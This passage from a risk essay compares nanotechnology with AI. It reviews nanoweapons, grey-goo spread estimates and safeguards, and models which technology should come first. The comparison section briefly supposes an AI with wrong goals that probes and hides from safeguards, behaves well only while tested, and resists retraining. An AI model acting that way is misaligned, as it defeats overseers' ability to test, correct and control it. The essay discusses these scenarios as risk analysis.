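Nanotechnology might also replace existing weapons with less dangerous ones. Snodin finds it very plausible that states would develop weapons that are more useful to them than nuclear or biological weapons and less likely to cause extinction. Umbrello and Baum similarly argue that most states already prefer precise weapons, which cause less unintended destruction but are expensive. If nanotechnology made these weapons cheap, the United States and Russia might feel able to give up their nuclear arsenals. This would remove the risk of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail.

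This hope has two problems. Governments are more willing to use precise weapons, as Umbrello and Baum acknowledge. And if a new weapon could destroy an enemy's nuclear missiles before launch, the enemy would have a reason to launch them early. Snodin finds it just as plausible that nanotechnology would give states weapons more likely to cause extinction than their current ones, and thinks some states would want such weapons if the strategic benefit seemed large enough.

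### Small groups and mass surveillance

An arms race between governments at least involves a limited number of decision-makers. Snodin also thinks it plausible that, if society fails to regulate the technology, ordinary people will have machines able to make nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens or something worse. Users would not need skill. As Phoenix and Treder point out, a single unrestricted nanofactory could make any weapon for which it had a design.

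The risk of a global catastrophe depends heavily on how many people own unrestricted nanofactories. If a billion people own them, and each owner has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 63%. With a thousand owners and the same individual odds, the chance is one in a million.

These odds are invented. Phoenix has some hope that the threat won't materialize. He told GiveWell that people have not pursued many of the dangerous uses of biotechnology, and that petrol might once have sounded frightening too, but its use in starting fires never became a major threat. Neither example is very reassuring, because biotechnology still takes skill and a fire started with petrol can't spread around the world.

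Governments would therefore want to keep nanofactories away from most people, and to watch anyone who might have one. Cheap, tiny sensors would make this surveillance easier, but they would also help a dictator. Phoenix and Treder worry about a single global government that nobody could remove, and regard permanent subjugation as a terminal catastrophe even if the rulers killed no one.

Umbrello and Baum can't tell whether better surveillance would be good or bad overall. It could deter terrorists by making success unlikely, and citizens could use the same sensors to record abuses by police and officials. Much depends on who controls the recordings. AI could create a similar danger without nanotechnology, because it can analyse video and messages from cameras and phones people already have.

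### Why grey goo would have to be deliberate

The best-known danger of nanotechnology is grey goo, in which self-copying machines spread through the environment and consume it. Drexler raised this possibility in *Engines of Creation*, where he wrote that humanity could not risk certain kinds of accidents with self-copying assemblers.

He later changed his mind about accidents because his idea of the technology had changed. The assemblers he described in 1986 could move, so it was easy to imagine one escaping. A nanofactory can make another nanofactory, but neither can move or find its own materials, much as a 3D printer that prints its own parts can't supply its own plastic.

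Phoenix listed for GiveWell the features somebody would have to add to a manufacturing system. The factory and the equipment that processes its feedstock would have to be tiny and mobile. Each machine would need a small, efficient computer and a way to gather raw materials, and would have to be too small to clean up easily. Engineers have no reason to add all of these features, and such a machine is unlikely to appear by mistake.

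Both men therefore rank grey goo below weapons and arms races. It would be harder to make, so other weapons would probably come first. Phoenix and Treder also see no apparent commercial value and no significant military value in it, since weapons that don't copy themselves would be easier to use and more effective for most purposes.

But Phoenix thinks somebody will probably try to make it eventually. He and Treder mention irresponsible hobbyists, apocalyptic sects and blackmailers. A government might also want it as a threat, just as governments keep nuclear weapons they hope never to use.

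Grey goo might not work. Richard Jones told GiveWell that precisely manufactured machines probably couldn't outperform organisms at the tasks organisms already do. Bacteria have had billions of years to become good at finding food and copying themselves. But a machine made of something that nothing can digest would have no predators, so it might spread even if it were less efficient than a bacterium.

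### How fast grey goo could spread

The most detailed analysis is *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. Freitas wanted to know whether people would have time to respond if nanoreplicators started doing this.

He estimates that the smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10^15 kg. If nothing else slowed them down, the descendants of one replicator could use up all the carbon in living things in just over two hours.

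Real replicators would spread more slowly. If the wind carried them at 10 metres per second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point, though many starting points would shorten this. The replicators might also run short of some elements. Existing designs for nanoscale machines use much more sulphur than living things contain, which could make copying up to 41 times slower, but a better design might need less sulphur.

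Waste heat is a harder limit to avoid. Freitas assumes that the replicators would release 100 megajoules for every kilogram they made. Converting all living matter would then release about 5 × 10^23 joules. The Earth can lose this extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more into space. If $E$ is the heat released, $A$ is the Earth's surface area, $\varepsilon$ measures how well the surface radiates, $\sigma$ is a physical constant, $T$ is the absolute temperature and $P$ is the heat arriving from the Sun, the shortest possible time is

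$$t = \frac{E}{A\varepsilon\sigma T^4 - P}$$

If the Earth warmed by 4 °C, it would radiate 1.85 × 10^17 watts while receiving 1.75 × 10^17 watts from the Sun. The difference is 10^16 watts, so the replicators would need about 5 × 10^7 seconds, or 20 months. Working faster would heat the planet more and make them easier to detect.

The result depends heavily on the assumed energy use. These are Freitas's minimum times for the final stage, converted from seconds:

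| Warming | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 19 °C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| To the boiling point of water | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas chose 100 megajoules because a machine that eats every kind of living matter would need complicated chemistry, and he doubted that early designs could be much more efficient than enzymes. By his estimate, plants and other photosynthetic organisms use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. A figure between 10 and 100 megajoules seems reasonable, which would give people between two and twenty months.

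Heat alone would give less warning than that. In one of Freitas's examples, the replicators copy themselves every 100 seconds, and heat begins to slow their growth only when their total mass reaches 50 million tonnes. If the replicators were already spread around the world, they could reach that mass in less than two hours. Satellites would have to detect local hot spots well before the planet's average temperature changed.

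Freitas also considers replicators in other environments. Machines on the sea floor would be the easiest to detect, since their heat would be measurable when they together weighed about 20,000 tonnes and had used less than a billionth of the ocean's carbon. Solar-powered machines floating in the air would be the hardest. They could block 1% of sunlight within two days of their release and nearly all of it three and a half hours later. After that, they would grow much more slowly because they would shade each other.

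He proposes defending against the airborne machines with a fleet of small flying robots that don't copy themselves. Each would pull a fine net through the air, and together they could filter the whole atmosphere in about a day. This would require 88 kg of robots at each of a million sites, or 88,000 tonnes in all. The sky could still go dark before they finished, but probably only for a few days.

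Freitas concludes that people could detect every kind of grey goo he examined early enough to stop it. This is true only if monitoring systems and cleanup robots are already in place, and building the robots would require advanced nanotechnology. The first country to develop nanofactories would therefore face a period when somebody might be able to make grey goo before anybody had built the defence. Freitas and Merkle report that Bill Joy, the computer scientist who in 2000 called for an end to nanotechnology research, also objected to a nanotechnological shield. A fleet of robots that filters all the world's air would be dangerous if its software failed or an enemy took control of it.

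### Safeguards

According to the notes of his conversation with Open Philanthropy, Drexler suggested that manufacturers could limit nanofactories to a range of products that excludes weapons, since a nanofactory could make only what its programming language can specify. Phoenix and Treder propose a stricter version, in which the public would get machines that assemble ready-made blocks, each about a micrometre wide, and the makers of the blocks would leave out dangerous functions. Users would have a reason to prefer these machines because assembling blocks would be faster and use less energy than starting from molecules.

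Such limits could work well against ordinary criminals but much less well against governments, which would own unrestricted factories or could build them. Anyone who stole one unrestricted factory could also use it to make more. Many products have both peaceful and military uses, such as a delivery drone that can carry a bomb.

The Foresight Institute's guidelines, first drafted in 1999, deal mainly with accidents. Under them, developers should not build machines that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Developers can follow this rule by making a machine depend on an artificial fuel, or by using the "broadcast architecture", in which the machine receives its instructions from a central computer and stops working without them. Freitas wanted to go further, with an immediate international moratorium on building artificial organisms that can forage and copy themselves.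 Accidental grey goo is already unlikely, so deliberate misuse matters more. The guidelines help least with this danger, because somebody who wants a weapon can ignore them.

Inspection would have to cover deliberate misuse. Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba, writing about biotechnology in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, explain why inspection works fairly well for nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium takes large, expensive facilities that are hard to hide, and international inspectors can monitor more than a thousand nuclear sites. Biology has no comparable bottleneck. Nanofactories would be more like biology, because they are small and Drexler thinks they could take carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen from the air, a supply inspectors couldn't control.

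Large-scale production would still be detectable from its power use. A hidden workshop that drew 10 kilowatts, roughly what a few electric ovens use, could make 86 kg of products a day at 10 megajoules per kilogram, or just over 1 kg at Phoenix's figure of 720. Inspectors might therefore detect a workshop making enough weapons for a secret army, but probably not one making only enough for a terrorist attack.

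Phoenix and Treder also suggest an open research organization that would develop defences and give them to everyone, so that countries could protect themselves without secret military programmes. By 2014 Phoenix had also come to favour a more open approach to developing nanofactories. He thought that a public community of hobbyists and academics would be safer than a government project, because progress would be gradual, the military would not be in charge, and no country would be likely to get far ahead. However, openness also gives small groups easier access to the technology, even if it makes an arms race less likely.

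Freitas and Merkle argue against banning the research altogether, because they think a ban would fail and would mostly stop responsible groups from developing defences. This worry is reasonable once several countries are close to a nanofactory. It is less persuasive now, when very few organizations are working towards one, so a ban would have little to suppress.

### How the dangers differ from those of AI

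Most nanotechnology disasters begin with someone deciding to make a weapon or a replicator. The main exceptions are environmental damage and accidental wars, in which autonomous weapons react to each other faster than people can intervene. Phoenix and Treder suggest that waste heat from billions of nanofactories might upset the climate, but this seems unlikely. By Freitas's figures, 4 °C of warming would take 10^16 watts, about 500 times the world's present energy use.

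People can deliberately misuse both nanotechnology and general AI, but well-meaning developers could also build an AI system with the wrong goals and fail to notice. This difference favors nanotechnology, since very few people want to destroy the world. The advantage is reduced because an arms race can end in catastrophe even if every government involved wants to avoid one.

A nanofactory has no aims of its own, so it won't look for a way around its safeguards. An AI with the wrong goals might test each safeguard and hide what it was doing. A hostile government can do this too, but it consists of people who want to survive and can negotiate. Grey goo couldn't plan, but if its copies varied, selection would favor those that avoided the cleanup robots.

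People would probably get more warning of nanotechnology than of AI. Snodin expects a long period of development with clear signs of progress. Most of the experts who spoke to Open Philanthropy thought a close observer was very unlikely to be surprised unless a government ran a secret project. Phoenix thought there might be no warning of such a project, because a government could hire competent scientists whom nobody would miss. CBN made progress for years without publishing it, which gives his view some support.

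Anyone can see that AI systems are becoming more capable, because companies sell them. It is much harder to see whether a particular system has dangerous goals, since a capable system might recognize a test and behave well until the test is over. Once the first nanotechnology factory works, engineers can know exactly what it does, but the number of factories could grow a thousandfold in a month, leaving little warning of the increase in capability.

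AI is currently easier to monitor than nanotechnology because developers of the most capable systems still need large data centres. Nanotechnology research needs only ordinary-looking laboratories, and a finished nanofactory could fit on a desk.

Errors in a nanofactory's products are easy to correct as long as the products stay inside it. Developers can also retrain a faulty AI if they notice the fault and the system doesn't prevent them. Some errors are permanent with either technology. Nobody can undo a war fought with nanofactory-built weapons or recall a design file after thousands of people have copied it. It may also be impossible to regain control from an AI more capable than its developers.

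On these five points, nanotechnology looks safer than AI in how its disasters would begin and in how easily engineers can fix early mistakes, but it looks harder to monitor once the first factory exists. Its advantages would help most if governments were careful and cooperative. If governments were hostile, nanofactories might be nearly as dangerous as AI, because those governments would intend to use them for harm.

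### What the estimates measure

The only survey here that asked the same people about both technologies is Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. In July 2008 they asked participants at a conference on such risks in Oxford to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
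|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |

The participants' median estimate of the probability of extinction from any cause was 19%. They agreed with Drexler and Phoenix that nanotechnology weapons were a greater danger than accidents, and rated the danger ten times as high. They also seem to have thought that an AI catastrophe large enough to kill a billion people would kill everyone, since their medians for those two outcomes are the same. For nanotechnology weapons, the median for extinction is half the median for a billion deaths.

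The survey was informal, and the report on it doesn't give the number of participants. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, which could have raised the medians if some people meant zero. The participants were attending a conference on global catastrophes, so they probably worried about them more than most people do. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% for nanotechnology weapons but only 4% for all wars combined, so they either expected such weapons to be used mainly outside wars or gave inconsistent answers.

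Even experts on these subjects disagreed widely. In a 2008 Econlib post, a contributor to *Global Catastrophic Risks* wrote that only nuclear war gave him pause after he finished the book. He wasn't sure that AI, nanotechnology or the other threats were more dangerous to his readers than air travel.

Recent estimates for AI come from different people and concern different questions. Kokotajlo estimated in 2026 that there would still be a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe if the United States and China adopted a favourable political agreement like Plan A. This is one forecaster's judgement rather than a survey median. He made it when general AI seemed only a few years away, while the Oxford participants were guessing about technology that might not exist for decades.

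The 15% therefore can't be compared directly with the survey's 5% for nanotechnology. The 5% combines the chance that somebody builds the weapons before 2100 with the chance that they then cause extinction. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Snodin gives a 20–70% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible, and a median arrival date of 2110 if it is. Take 50% for feasibility, and perhaps 45% for the chance that a feasible technology arrives by 2100. Together these give about 22%. If the overall risk of extinction is 5%, the risk once the technology exists is

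$$\frac{0.05}{0.5 \times 0.45} \approx 0.22$$

At the two ends of Snodin's range for feasibility, the answer would be 56% or 16%. Nobody has estimated 22%, which combines guesses that different people made 14 years apart. But anyone choosing between the two routes needs an estimate that assumes people build nanofactories, as the proposal does, because a low overall estimate may only mean that the technology is unlikely to work.

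The categories also overlap. If a superintelligent AI killed people with weapons from a nanofactory, a survey participant could have counted the deaths in either category. Nobody appears to have asked a large group of experts how dangerous nanofactories would be if they were developed during a halt on general AI, which is what the proposal would involve.

### Whether the benefits outweigh the harms

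Umbrello and Baum tried to work out whether atomically precise manufacturing would be good for the world overall. They treat its total value as a sum of its effects on different parts of life. They don't put numbers on any of them, but they judge whether each is likely to be good or bad:

| Area | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Material wealth | Good, but modest |
| Environment | Very good, perhaps the largest effect |
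| Military | Good for nuclear disarmament, bad for violence by rogue states and terrorists |
| Surveillance | Unclear |
| AI | Bad, because AI could improve itself faster |
| Space travel | Very good, but less urgent |

They expect only a modest gain from wealth because much of the world is already rich by historical standards, and extra money matters less to people who have plenty. The environmental gain comes mainly from cheap solar panels and from machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They set grey goo aside because making it would take great skill and few people want to destroy all life.

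They tentatively conclude that the technology would do more good than harm. They argue that climate change is a large and well-established risk, while the dangers from AI and rogue groups are more speculative. They say their conclusion could change if either danger turned out to be relatively large.

Events since 2018 have weakened their case. General AI now looks much closer, so the harm from speeding it up deserves more weight than they gave it. Solar panels have also become much cheaper without nanotechnology, which reduces the environmental benefit nanotechnology would add. Their conclusion might still hold in a world that had reliably stopped the development of general AI, but nanofactories would make it harder to keep that development stopped.

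Adding up the effects is also a questionable method when one of them could be extinction. A war that killed everyone would cancel the gains in wealth, the environment and space travel. Umbrello and Baum acknowledge that their sum leaves out connections between the areas. If it included them, a small chance of extinction could outweigh several large benefits.

### Why concern faded

Worry about nanotechnology peaked in the early 2000s. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) describes how Joy's essay introduced many campaign groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until the safety issues were dealt with.

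Scientists who wanted funding for ordinary nanoscale research did not welcome this attention. Phoenix told GiveWell that many leaders in the field, including some at the National Nanotechnology Initiative, decided to oppose work on nanofactories because they feared that talk of its risks would lead politicians to cut their budgets. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with Adam Marblestone (2014), many scientists also avoided the subject because being associated with speculation and alarm could have damaged their careers.

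Regulators and campaigners worked on a more immediate problem, the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment. According to The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, a broad consensus was forming only on the need to study these effects. Some ethicists also argued that discussing nanofactories distracted from such problems and made speculative futures seem more credible than they were.

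Supporters of nanofactories also gave people less to fear by explaining that grey goo would not happen by accident. They considered arms races the more serious danger, but these never caught the public's imagination in the same way.

Slow progress also made people worry less about nanotechnology. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, the abstract of a talk at the 2008 Oxford conference, Treder and Phoenix called molecular manufacturing a "near-future development". Eighteen years later nobody has built a nanofactory, while AI has gone from a research topic to something that people use every day. It makes sense to worry less about a technology that has not arrived, but slow progress and careful public relations are not evidence that nanofactories would be safe. Anyone who proposes to build them quickly has to answer the old arguments about weapons again.

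## Whether AI or nanotechnology should come first

If people will eventually build both general AI and nanofactories, it matters which they build first. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both want AI first. Their main argument is that safe AI would help people deal with nanotechnology, while nanotechnology wouldn't help people make AI safe. Someone can accept this argument and still think AI is the more dangerous technology.

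### How the argument changed

Yudkowsky's early version of the argument, in *The Plan to Singularity*, was mostly about war. He expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war that might kill everyone, because nanoweapons lack the features that had made nuclear war unlikely. His solution was to create a mind smarter than any human, with enough power to prevent the catastrophe. He didn't think the world was in a position to be picky about what kind of mind it got.

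He compared technologies by the year each would arrive if work continued at its current pace and none of the others arrived first to speed it up. By this measure, nanotechnology was due around 2010, AI in 2020 and brain emulation in 2040. He thought a determined effort could put AI ahead of nanotechnology because AI was easy to invest in, while emulation was hard to speed up. He also thought that people who trusted an emulated human more than an AI would be wrong to sabotage AI research, because that would mainly make a nanotechnological war more likely.

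He also planned for losing the race to nanotechnology. He wanted designs ready for space stations where part of humanity could outlast a war. But he thought the most effective step was to prepare an AI design that could run on nanocomputers and make up for its crude methods with brute force, as the chess computer Deep Blue had done against Garry Kasparov. AI could then follow almost as soon as nanocomputers were available.

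By 2008 Yudkowsky had changed his mind about brute force and counted cheap computing power as a danger. In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) still wanted AI first, but only "Friendly AI", whose goals are good for people. He wrote that the right order has little to do with how dangerous each technology is by itself, and that people should ask whether success with one would help with the other. Friendly AI could help people with nanotechnology, whereas people who survived nanotechnology would still have to deal with AI.

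The conclusion stayed the same while the main reason for it changed, which is a little suspicious. But the later reason is better, because it doesn't depend on nanotechnology arriving soon.

Bostrom had already made a similar argument in 2002, as part of a policy he called differential technological development. *Existential Risks* defines this as trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Bostrom proposed it because he doubted that a ban on a profitable technology could be fully effective. Governments and funders can still affect how fast each technology develops, and so perhaps which comes first. The policy means working on vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons and, in nanotechnology, putting defences in place before many independent powers can attack.

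He thought superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, was worth having early despite its dangers. People would have to face those dangers at some point anyway. Superintelligence would also speed up nanotechnology so much that less time would pass between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences.

A year later, Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that if superintelligence comes first, people have to survive it but may then avoid the risk from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive both. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Care and speed conflict if care takes time. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he acknowledges that the case for getting AI early assumes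 it would be equally risky whenever people built it. If the risk falls as researchers learn more, delay may be worthwhile.

### A model with four probabilities

A simple model shows how much nanotechnology would have to help with AI to justify putting it first. It uses four probabilities:

- $a$ is the chance that humanity survives the arrival of AI if AI comes first.
- $n'$ is the chance that it then survives the arrival of nanotechnology, with help from AI.
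- $n$ is the chance that it survives the arrival of nanotechnology if nanotechnology comes first.
- $a'$ is the chance that it then survives the arrival of AI.

If AI comes first, the chance of surviving both technologies is $a \times n'$, where $a$ is the chance of surviving AI and $n'$ is the chance of then surviving nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is $n \times a'$, where $n$ is the chance of surviving nanotechnology and $a'$ is the chance of then surviving AI. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argue that $n'$ is larger than $n$, while $a'$ is no larger than $a$. If they are right about both, the chance of surviving both technologies is always higher with AI first.

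Suppose that $a$ is 0.7, $n'$ is 0.98 and $n$ is 0.8. These numbers are purely illustrative, though an $n$ of 0.8 is close to the rough 22% risk that follows from the 2008 Oxford survey and Snodin's guesses. AI first then gives a 69% chance of surviving both. Nanotechnology first does better only if

$$a' > \frac{a \times n'}{n} = \frac{0.7 \times 0.98}{0.8} \approx 0.86$$

Having nanotechnology already would need to cut the risk from AI by more than half, from 30% to about 14%, just to make up for the danger that nanotechnology adds.

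The result depends heavily on how risky AI is to begin with. This table keeps $n'$ at 0.98 and shows how large $a'$ would have to be:

| Chance of surviving AI if it comes first | $a'$ needed if $n$ is 0.8 | $a'$ needed if $n$ is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | impossible | 93% |
| 70% | 86% | 72% |
| 40% | 49% | 41% |
| 20% | 25% | 21% |

Someone who gives AI a 90% chance of going well shouldn't want nanotechnology first at $n = 0.8$, because even perfectly safe AI afterwards wouldn't make up for the added risk. If they gave AI a 20% chance, a small improvement in that chance would be enough to justify developing nanotechnology first. The case for nanotechnology first is strongest for people who are very pessimistic about AI, which may be why MIRI has taken more interest in it than most.

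### The price of waiting

The model leaves out how long each stage lasts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk continues for as long as people remain in some situation. For example, waiting twice as long roughly doubles the chance of a large asteroid impact. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and ends when the transition does. Developing AI early reduces exposure to state risks that safe AI could remove, but hurrying may make the transition more dangerous.

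According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom considers the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI. An objection in the same discussion is that he may be underestimating the state risks, given the apparent absence of aliens. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars, yet nobody has seen signs of a civilization spreading among them, so something seems to stop nearly every planet from producing one. A hostile superintelligence is a poor explanation, because it could spread through space just as visibly as its makers. If the obstacle is still ahead of humanity, it may therefore be something that comes before AI.

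A war fought with nanofactory-built weapons would fit this description. But we may already have passed the obstacle, for example if life hardly ever begins. One reader also pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet. The absence of any sign of alien civilizations is therefore weak evidence for hurrying.

*Differential technological development*, a post that applies a simple model to survey answers, found that speeding up AI could easily reduce the total risk of the worst catastrophes, but that different estimates of some very uncertain inputs would reverse this result. The median answers in the Oxford survey imply a 14% chance of extinction by 2100 from causes other than AI, or about 0.15% a year. At that rate, getting safe AI ten years earlier could remove at most about 1.5 percentage points of risk, so hurrying would be worthwhile only if it added less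 than that to the risk from AI itself.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, turns this trade-off into a rule. Let $h$ be the yearly risk from everything except AI, and let $s(t)$ be the chance that AI goes well if people launch it at time $t$. The chance of surviving until the launch and then surviving AI is

$$e^{-ht} \times s(t)$$

This is largest when $s(t)$ is growing at a proportional rate of $h$. Before then, the safety gained by waiting outweighs the added background risk. Suppose that AI has a 70% chance of going well and that another year of research would raise this to 71%, a proportional gain of about 1.4%. With a background risk of 0.15% a year, people should wait. If nanofactories raised the background risk to 2% a year, people should launch AI immediately.

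This is a serious problem for anyone who wants nanotechnology first to gain time. If nanotechnology makes the world more dangerous, people also have a good reason to hurry AI. A risk of 2% a year would add up to the model's 20% risk from nanotechnology in about eleven years.

### Whether nanotechnology would make AI safer

Nanotechnology might help with AI more than Yudkowsky and Bostrom think. It might give alignment researchers more time, or give a responsible government the means to restrain reckless AI projects. Either effect would raise $a'$.

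The extra time for alignment research comes mainly from holding back AI. Suppose governments halt general AI for fifteen years while engineers build a nanofactory. Alignment researchers would gain the same fifteen years if nobody built one, so a fair comparison has to assume the halt in both cases. If the halt raised the chance of AI going well from 70% to 85%, then with the other numbers unchanged, developing nanotechnology first would not be justified even if AI developed afterward were perfectly safe. The benefits of building the nanofactory first include only what it adds to the halt, such as better enforcement or a few extra years.

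A world that survives nanotechnology might also be better prepared for AI. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom imagines that a laboratory builds a general-purpose assembler when destructive replicators are much easier to make than defences against them. Designs for the replicators are already on the internet, and other laboratories are close to building their own assemblers. He thinks the only option would be to restrict assemblers everywhere until defences are ready, if necessary by force against countries that refuse. A world that managed this would have inspectors, monitoring equipment and experience of enforcing a global limit, all of which could help it control AI.

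Even without new institutions, surviving nanotechnology would be evidence that governments were competent, but this selection effect is fairly small. Suppose half of all possible worlds are well governed, with a 95% chance of surviving nanotechnology and a 90% chance of surviving AI. In the other half, the chances are 65% and 50%. The averages are 80% and 70%, as in the original example. Among the worlds that survive nanotechnology, the average chance of surviving AI is 74%, which is better than 70% but well short of the 86% needed.

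Nanotechnology would also lower $a'$ by making the computers for AI cheaper. Yudkowsky wanted to save the world, yet his old fallback plan was to build AI by brute force on the first available nanocomputers. Others might well do the same if nanotechnology frightened them as much as it frightened him in 2000.

Bostrom allows one main exception. If brain emulation is a better route to superintelligence than AI built from scratch, nanotechnology would help a great deal. Emulations might inherit human values, and they might be better at controlling a later AI because they would be closer to it in ability. But human values are not always good, and a project to emulate the brain might produce brain-like AI first. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but its overall effect is unclear once the later transition to AI is included.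 In the model, emulation adds a third factor. If people have an 80% chance of surviving nanotechnology and a 90% chance of surviving emulation, the later AI would need about a 95% chance of going well for this path to beat developing AI first.

The remaining possibility is that nanotechnology lets people avoid building general AI at all. In the example, an 80% chance of surviving nanotechnology alone beats a 69% chance of surviving both, provided that the ban on general AI lasts. Suppose the ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, and that AI has a 70% chance of going well if it fails. The overall chance of survival is then about 71% after fifty years, still slightly better than AI first, and about 65% after a hundred. Bostrom's argument assumes that someone will eventually build superintelligence if it is possible, and a ban with any constant risk of failure delays that conclusion but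 does not change it.

### Safe AI and the AI that people are likely to build

The strongest objection to developing AI first concerns $n'$. A value of 0.98 makes sense for a superintelligence that wants to protect everyone and is powerful enough to do it. But Bostrom himself warned in 2003 that its creators might build it to serve only themselves. An AI company could also make its systems obedient and then sell them to governments that distrust each other. Each government could ask its AI for better nanoweapons before anyone had agreed on how to control such weapons.

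In that world, AI would be safe only in the sense that it did what its owners wanted, and it might not make nanotechnology any safer. If $n'$ were only 0.8, the same as $n$, developing AI first would lose its advantage, and developing nanotechnology first would be the better choice if it made AI even slightly safer. If AI sped up an arms race so much that $n'$ fell to 0.7, developing nanotechnology first would be better as long as $a'$ was above 0.61, so it could be the better choice even if it made AI somewhat more dangerous.

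The value of $a$ also depends on how people build AI. It is lower if two companies race to finish an AI than if a careful international project spends twenty years on it. But the people who failed to cooperate on AI would be the same people who had to cooperate on nanofactories, so $n$ would probably be lower as well. Supporters of nanotechnology therefore have to assume the same level of care for both technologies when they compare them.

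Obedient AI would still have one advantage over a nanofactory, because it could do research. AI as capable as a human expert could work on detecting replicators, checking compliance with a treaty, or making the next AI safer, if somebody asked it to. This is a reason to expect $n'$ to be higher than $n$ even in a divided world, but by much less than in the example.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly and then pausing

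In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers what timing would be best for people who are already alive, leaving out future generations. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die of something. If people can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because it would cure ageing, then building it immediately increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%.

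That calculation treats the choice as now or never. When people can wait for AI to become safer, he finds that they often should, though usually for less than ten years. In his basic model, the best delay is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the risk from AI if people launch it now, $r$ is how fast that risk declines, $m_0$ is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence, and $m_1$ is the yearly risk after it. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch AI at once.

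Bostrom doesn't discuss whether nanotechnology should come before or after AI, but his formula can show how it would affect the best delay. Nanotechnology could lower $m_0$ through better medicine or raise it through war. The table assumes that the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year:

| Yearly risk of death before AI | Best delay if AI risk starts at 20% | Best delay if AI risk starts at 50% |
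|---|---|---|
| Half the present level | 6.6 years | 15 years |
| Present level (2.5%) | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Twice the present level | none | 4.3 years |

Nanotechnology would help people wait for safer AI if it improved medicine before it made war more likely. Bostrom says that effective anti-ageing treatments could make the best date for AI considerably later, even before they arrived, if people expected them soon. But Yudkowsky argued in 2000 that machines able to work inside the body are far more advanced than weapons that work in the open air. If so, weapons would probably come first, and people would have more reason to hurry AI.

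Bostrom also thinks that time for safety research is more useful once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system instead of only its predecessors, and can use it to help with their work. He expects very fast progress for a few weeks or months after AGI arrives, and fairly fast progress for about another year. His advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to get to AGI quickly and then be prepared to pause before deploying it fully.

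If Bostrom is right, a long halt to let nanotechnology come first would gain time when it is less useful. Fifteen years of research on today's systems might still add more safety than six months with a finished AGI, but the longer delay would have much greater drawbacks. Bostrom also warns that computers and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, causing AI to advance explosively when the pause ended. In an extreme case, ordinary consumer hardware could run dangerous AI, and nobody could control it. Nanocomputers would make that case much more likely. However, his advice depends on somebody being able to stop at the last moment, when the leading company or country has the most to gain by continuing.

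The paper has angered some people who worry about AI. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, calls its position accelerationist in *Full speed ahead* and says he finds accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, one of the existing people whose interests the paper considers, and worries that AI may kill him before he is 65. In the comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's says he wouldn't argue that looking only at existing people is the correct approach. Counting future generations would make extinction much worse relative to a delay, and would usually favour waiting longer. The paper is therefore more useful for understanding how timing depends on medicine, war and safety research than for choosing a date.

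### Who can still change the order

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter compares strategies by how much cooperation they need. One well-funded group may be able to speed up a technology. Slowing one down usually takes a broad political movement, and stopping one completely tends to require everyone to agree. In 2000, when he thought nanotechnology was ahead, he could hope to change the order by speeding up AI, which was the easiest of these strategies.

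The position is now reversed, because general AI is probably only a few years away, while nanofactories would take at least ten years even with a well-funded programme. People who want nanotechnology first therefore have to hold back AI, which requires far more cooperation than letting AI come first by default.

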